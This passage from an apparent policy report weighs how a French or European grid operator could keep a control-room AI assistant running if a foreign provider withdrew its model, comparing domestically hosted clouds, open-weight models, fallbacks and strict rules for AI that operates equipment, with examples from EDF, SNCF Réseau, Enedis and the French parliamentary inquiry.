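An operator could use the best foreign model every day and keep a domestic one as a backup. The foreign provider would hold its model's weights, update the model and be able to stop it, while the operator would control the domestic model. The operator would have to test both models on the same alarms, and again whenever either one changed.

No operator appears to have announced such a pair of AI models, but French companies have comparable plans for other software. Every year, EDF tests its plan for rebuilding essential applications after a disaster. It now also plans for the possibility that a foreign government orders companies to stop serving it, and scores its applications on how easily they could move to another cloud. SNCF Réseau, which runs the French rail network, can return to earlier software versions or manual procedures.

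A fallback that nobody uses may not work when it is needed. For example, a certificate may have expired, or someone may have changed the format of the sensor data. Suppose such faults appear at random at a rate *λ*, and the operator finds and repairs them only in tests run at intervals of *T*. The chance that the fallback is broken at a random moment is 1 − (1 − e^(−*λT*))/(*λT*). With one fault every two years on average, the chance that the fallback is broken when the foreign model becomes unavailable is 21 per cent if the operator tests it yearly and 2 per cent if it tests monthly.

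Giving the domestic fallback model some of the real work would be better still. If a control room handled 200 alarms a day and sent every twentieth to that model, it would process 3,650 real alarms a year. Most faults would show up within a day, and dispatchers would learn where the model's explanations tend to be wrong, though they would still need practice working without either model.

A second supplier also helps when a failure is accidental. In July 2024 a faulty update from the American security company CrowdStrike grounded aircraft and forced hospitals to cancel operations around the world. Vincent Strubel, who heads the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, told the inquiry that France suffered relatively less, partly because it depended less on that product.

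### Strict rules for systems that act

A government could reserve its strictest requirements for AI that operates equipment. French infrastructure companies already treat their control systems differently from their office software. SNCF Réseau's control systems run on a closed network with no internet connection, while its non-critical applications may use Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Enedis, which distributes most of France's electricity, wrote its own grid-control software. The gas network company Natran uses a North American control product but has cut it off from outside services, and may consider replacing it over the next five to ten years.

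Natran's choice is a useful precedent for AI. A foreign product can meet a strict isolation rule, and replacing it with a domestic one can take years because so much field equipment depends on it.

It is hard to decide which systems are critical. The inquiry objects that French companies decide this themselves, with no common framework. Enedis relies on non-European mapping tools when it repairs faults and connects customers. These tools don't operate switches, but crews can't restore power if they can't find the cables. A rule based on function should therefore also cover whatever an operator needs to recover from a blackout.

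Human approval also provides little control if dispatchers accept every proposal within seconds. A regulator could test for this by planting wrong proposals in training exercises and counting how many the dispatchers reject. If they accept too many, the regulator could treat the assistant as a system that acts rather than one that only proposes actions.

For such systems, the rule could require the operator to keep the model's weights on site, run the model without an outside connection, and rehearse handing over to conventional automation. Advisory tools could come from any country, provided the operator had a working substitute. In both cases the operator would test the model on its own equipment and procedures. The regulator could accept general safety results from any laboratory it trusted, either under mutual recognition or by its own choice.

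### The grid operator's options

The table compares the four arrangements for the state-owned grid operator and its control-room assistant.

| | Foreign model in a domestically run cloud | Open-weight model on its own machines | Foreign model with domestic fallback | Strict rules only for systems that act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Limited, because the developer of a closed model usually keeps the weights private | Good, because engineers have the weights, though seldom the training records | Mixed, because engineers may see inside only the fallback | Good for control systems, which must have weights on site; optional for advisers |
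| Withdrawal | Some protection, if the host has a copy and may keep running it | Strong protection, because nobody abroad can disable the copy | Strong protection, if staff use the fallback regularly | Strong for control systems; advisers may stop, but dispatchers can take over |
| Model quality | High, with a delay while the host checks new versions | Lower, because open models trail the best closed ones | High in normal times, probably lower in a dispute | High for advice, because the operator can choose any model |
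| Testing | Foreign results apply if the version and filters match | Anyone can test the original, but adaptations need new tests | Most work, because there are two models and few outside tests of the domestic one | Most effort goes where errors do most damage |
| Access to restricted models | Still possible, but the host cannot grant it | Still possible, but only by separate agreement, since the weights are not public | Still possible, because foreign suppliers remain allowed | Still possible, because scanning a copy of software moves no equipment |

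For an assistant that only advises, the best choice is probably to rent a strong foreign model and keep an open-weight one on the operator's own machines as a fallback. The fallback doesn't have to be domestic to keep working if a foreign government orders the rented model cut off. A domestic model, such as an Indian or French one, would be worth the extra testing if it handled the local language better or made different mistakes from the rented model.

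If the operator later let the assistant carry out switching itself, the operator should run the assistant on a model it holds, with a conventional controller ready to take over. The operator could still use the foreign model to plan the next day's switching, since people would have time to check the proposals.

### Whether foreign law still reaches the service

Critics of these clouds say that local staff and data centres don't remove foreign control. heise online's *Dependencies in the Bundeswehr* reports that Roderich Kiesewetter, a conservative member of the German parliament, compares the Google cloud with the American F-35 fighter, which depends on the United States for maintenance and updates. Google calls the system a sealed "Fort Knox" for data. Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, who chairs the European Parliament's defence committee, sees little risk because the Bundeswehr would keep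 operational control, according to osna.fm's *German Military's Google Deal Faces Political Backlash*. A sealed system under Bundeswehr control is a good answer to fears of spying or a sudden shutdown, but a weaker one to Kiesewetter's point about maintenance, since the contract runs for ten years.

A cloud provider's ownership affects how far customers can rely on its promises. In January 2026 Amazon launched a European cloud with European staff and promised twelve months' notice before ending any service. The French inquiry objects that American orders also bind American companies' foreign subsidiaries, and that a presidential order might override the promise. Google has promised to give customers access to its code if it has to interrupt its service, so that they can run the software themselves. Customers would need skilled engineers to do this. They should also get the code before any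 dispute, because an export order could forbid Google from handing it over.

Bleu's defenders say French ownership avoids the problem. Capgemini's chief executive, Aiman Ezzat, testified under oath at a hearing in March that nobody at Microsoft has access to Bleu and that no extraterritorial law applies to it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 11*, 2026). Ezzat has an interest in saying so because Capgemini is an investor in Bleu, but the separation he describes removes the most direct way of stopping the service.

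SecNumCloud requires a host to be able to run the service with its own staff, but the inquiry notes that it gives no protection if the foreign supplier stops sending updates. Strubel warned that Europe would soon be in an untenable position without updates. A domestically run cloud therefore gives an operator time to find a replacement, and probably more time if the system is isolated from the internet.

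European companies can also give way to foreign pressure. The law firm CMS cites a Canadian order that required the local subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company, to produce data stored outside Canada. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court whom the United States had sanctioned, told the French inquiry that AXA and MSH International had stopped reimbursing his medical costs, although the payments involved no dollars and no Americans.

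Microsoft's French president told the inquiry in May 2026 that a general cut-off was extremely unlikely, because it would be "suicidal" for the company. She added that Microsoft is not the government. A month later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users, against the company's commercial interest.

### The cost of two systems

CMS argues that separate infrastructure, staff and legal structures would act as a "hidden tariff" that suppliers pass on to customers. It would prefer governments to judge a service mainly by its controls, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds, and by tested recovery plans. Those controls would protect data well, but an encryption key would not help an operator whose supplier had stopped running the model.

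The earlier estimate for Germany, a loss of about €14 million from 18 days without an advisory assistant, suggests roughly what a fallback is worth. If such a loss happened once in ten years, and a fallback preserved four-fifths of the assistant's savings, the fallback would be worth about €1.1 million a year. That might pay for some servers and a small team to maintain an open-weight model, but it would not pay for training a national model.

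A utility with unprotected substations should still secure those first. To address the cost objection, Capgemini proposes reducing only the high-risk dependencies, and only at an acceptable price. EDF does something similar with its office software, using independent French tools to exchange its most sensitive data and Microsoft's for the rest.
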